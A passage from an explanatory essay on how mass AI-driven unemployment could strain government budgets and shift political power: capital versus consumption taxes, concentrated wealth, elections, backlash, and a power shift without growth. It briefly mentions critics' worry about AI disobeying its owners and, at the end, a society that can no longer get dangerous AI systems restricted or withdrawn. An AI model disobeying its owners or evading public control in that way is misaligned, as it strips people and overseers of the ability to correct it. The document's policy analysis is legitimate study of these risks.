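Growth would make the payments easier to afford. The same payment per person would cost 6.4 percent of GDP if output were 1.4 times as large, and 2.6 percent if it were 3.5 times as large. But growth from automation can still increase a government's deficit. In Bastani and colleagues' main example, automation raises output by 12 percent, yet the deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of output. Almost all of the increase comes from income moving from labour to capital, which governments tax less. Spending on health care, education and other public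 services grows about as fast as the economy, so it doesn't offset the increase. If the government instead held services at their old level, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 percent of output. Their model has no unemployment, so payments to displaced workers would be an extra cost.

A higher capital tax also works only if the government can collect it from the owners of capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* shows that much depends on whether those owners live abroad. A country could lose 30 percent of its jobs to foreign AI and be unable to tax most of the profit.

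Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend relying more on consumption taxes as labour income shrinks, because capital owners pay them whenever they spend. These taxes also discourage investment less than taxes on ordinary returns to capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers taxing the use of AI and paying out the proceeds equally as a basic income.

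Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, rejects the premise that labor's share will fall and advises governments not to change their tax systems in anticipation. If Long is right and AI produced 40 percent of GDP, people would still earn a large part of the income from it, which is hard to combine with mass unemployment.

### Would voters and savers keep their power?

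Unemployed people can still vote, and in this scenario they and their families would be a very large voting bloc. They could elect a government that taxed AI heavily or restricted it. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that elections could continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI to advise them and to draft laws that few people understand.

Defenders of this view cite the British king. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he has no say in how the money is spent. One critic replied that English kings did not lose their power unnoticed, since Parliament's supporters fought Charles I and beheaded him. This history suggests that people with formal power tend to fight to keep it, though it doesn't show that they succeed.

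According to one influential theory, elites accepted democracy partly because they feared revolts and needed mass armies. Mass unemployment would weaken strikes but could make revolts more likely, because millions of people would have time to protest and little to lose. The government's response would depend heavily on whether police and soldiers were still people who might side with the protesters.

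#### Pensions and shares

Many people own part of the economy through pension funds, so they would receive some of AI's profits. But the richest 10 percent of US households hold about 71 percent of household wealth, according to the survey by Karger and colleagues. In the budget example, 15 percent of GDP moves from wages to capital. If that income were divided in the same proportions as household wealth, the other 90 percent of households would receive only about 4 percent of GDP.

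Unemployed people who live on dividends from their savings also depend entirely on the state to protect their property, because they have no wages to fall back on if they lose it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest creating public investment funds or giving everyone a stake in AI companies before wages fall. Either would spread ownership more widely, though a public fund would again give the government control of the income.

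Some critics think people as a group would keep control as long as AI does what its owners want, because each person could have AI systems that invested for them and defended their interests. These critics worry more about AI disobeying its owners, or about a few people gaining power over everyone else. The second danger would be enough to change who holds power inside a country. Someone with no job and few savings would lose influence even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

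#### A backlash before unemployment gets that high

Voters would probably demand action long before unemployment reached 30 percent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Governments might tax or ban some uses of AI, and a society in turmoil might be unable to keep building data centres.

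A backlash could therefore prevent the scenario, but it might come too late. If unemployment rose from 5 to 30 percent over four years, most of the increase might come before a government elected in the first year faced another election. The official rate could also understate the change if many displaced workers stopped looking for jobs.

So far, voters have had little unemployment from AI to react to. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory found unemployment hadn't risen faster among US workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among less exposed workers. Anthropic has an interest in this finding, but the finding is consistent with the low national unemployment rate.

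### A change of power without growth

Power could shift in this way even if AI did not raise output. If AI made up 40 percent of GDP and 40 percent of the workforce were idle, but output were the same as it would have been without AI, growth would come nowhere near Christiano's doubling times or 30 percent a year. Yet labour's share of income would fall from 60 to 36 percent, and paying the unemployed at the same rate as before would cost 12 percent of GDP. To cover this, the government would have to tax capital income at about 45 percent. Labour would then supply only 32 percent of the revenue from taxes on labour and capital, down from 74 percent.

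Conflict could even be worse without growth, because every dollar that goes to the unemployed has to come from someone else. When output rises 3.5-fold, the government can support the unemployed and still leave owners much richer than before.

To tell whether power had shifted, we would need to know who owned the AI, whether police and soldiers could still refuse orders, and whether elections could still change how the country used AI. If the public could no longer get dangerous systems restricted or withdrawn, the country might have passed Kokotajlo's point of no return while GDP was still growing at an ordinary rate.
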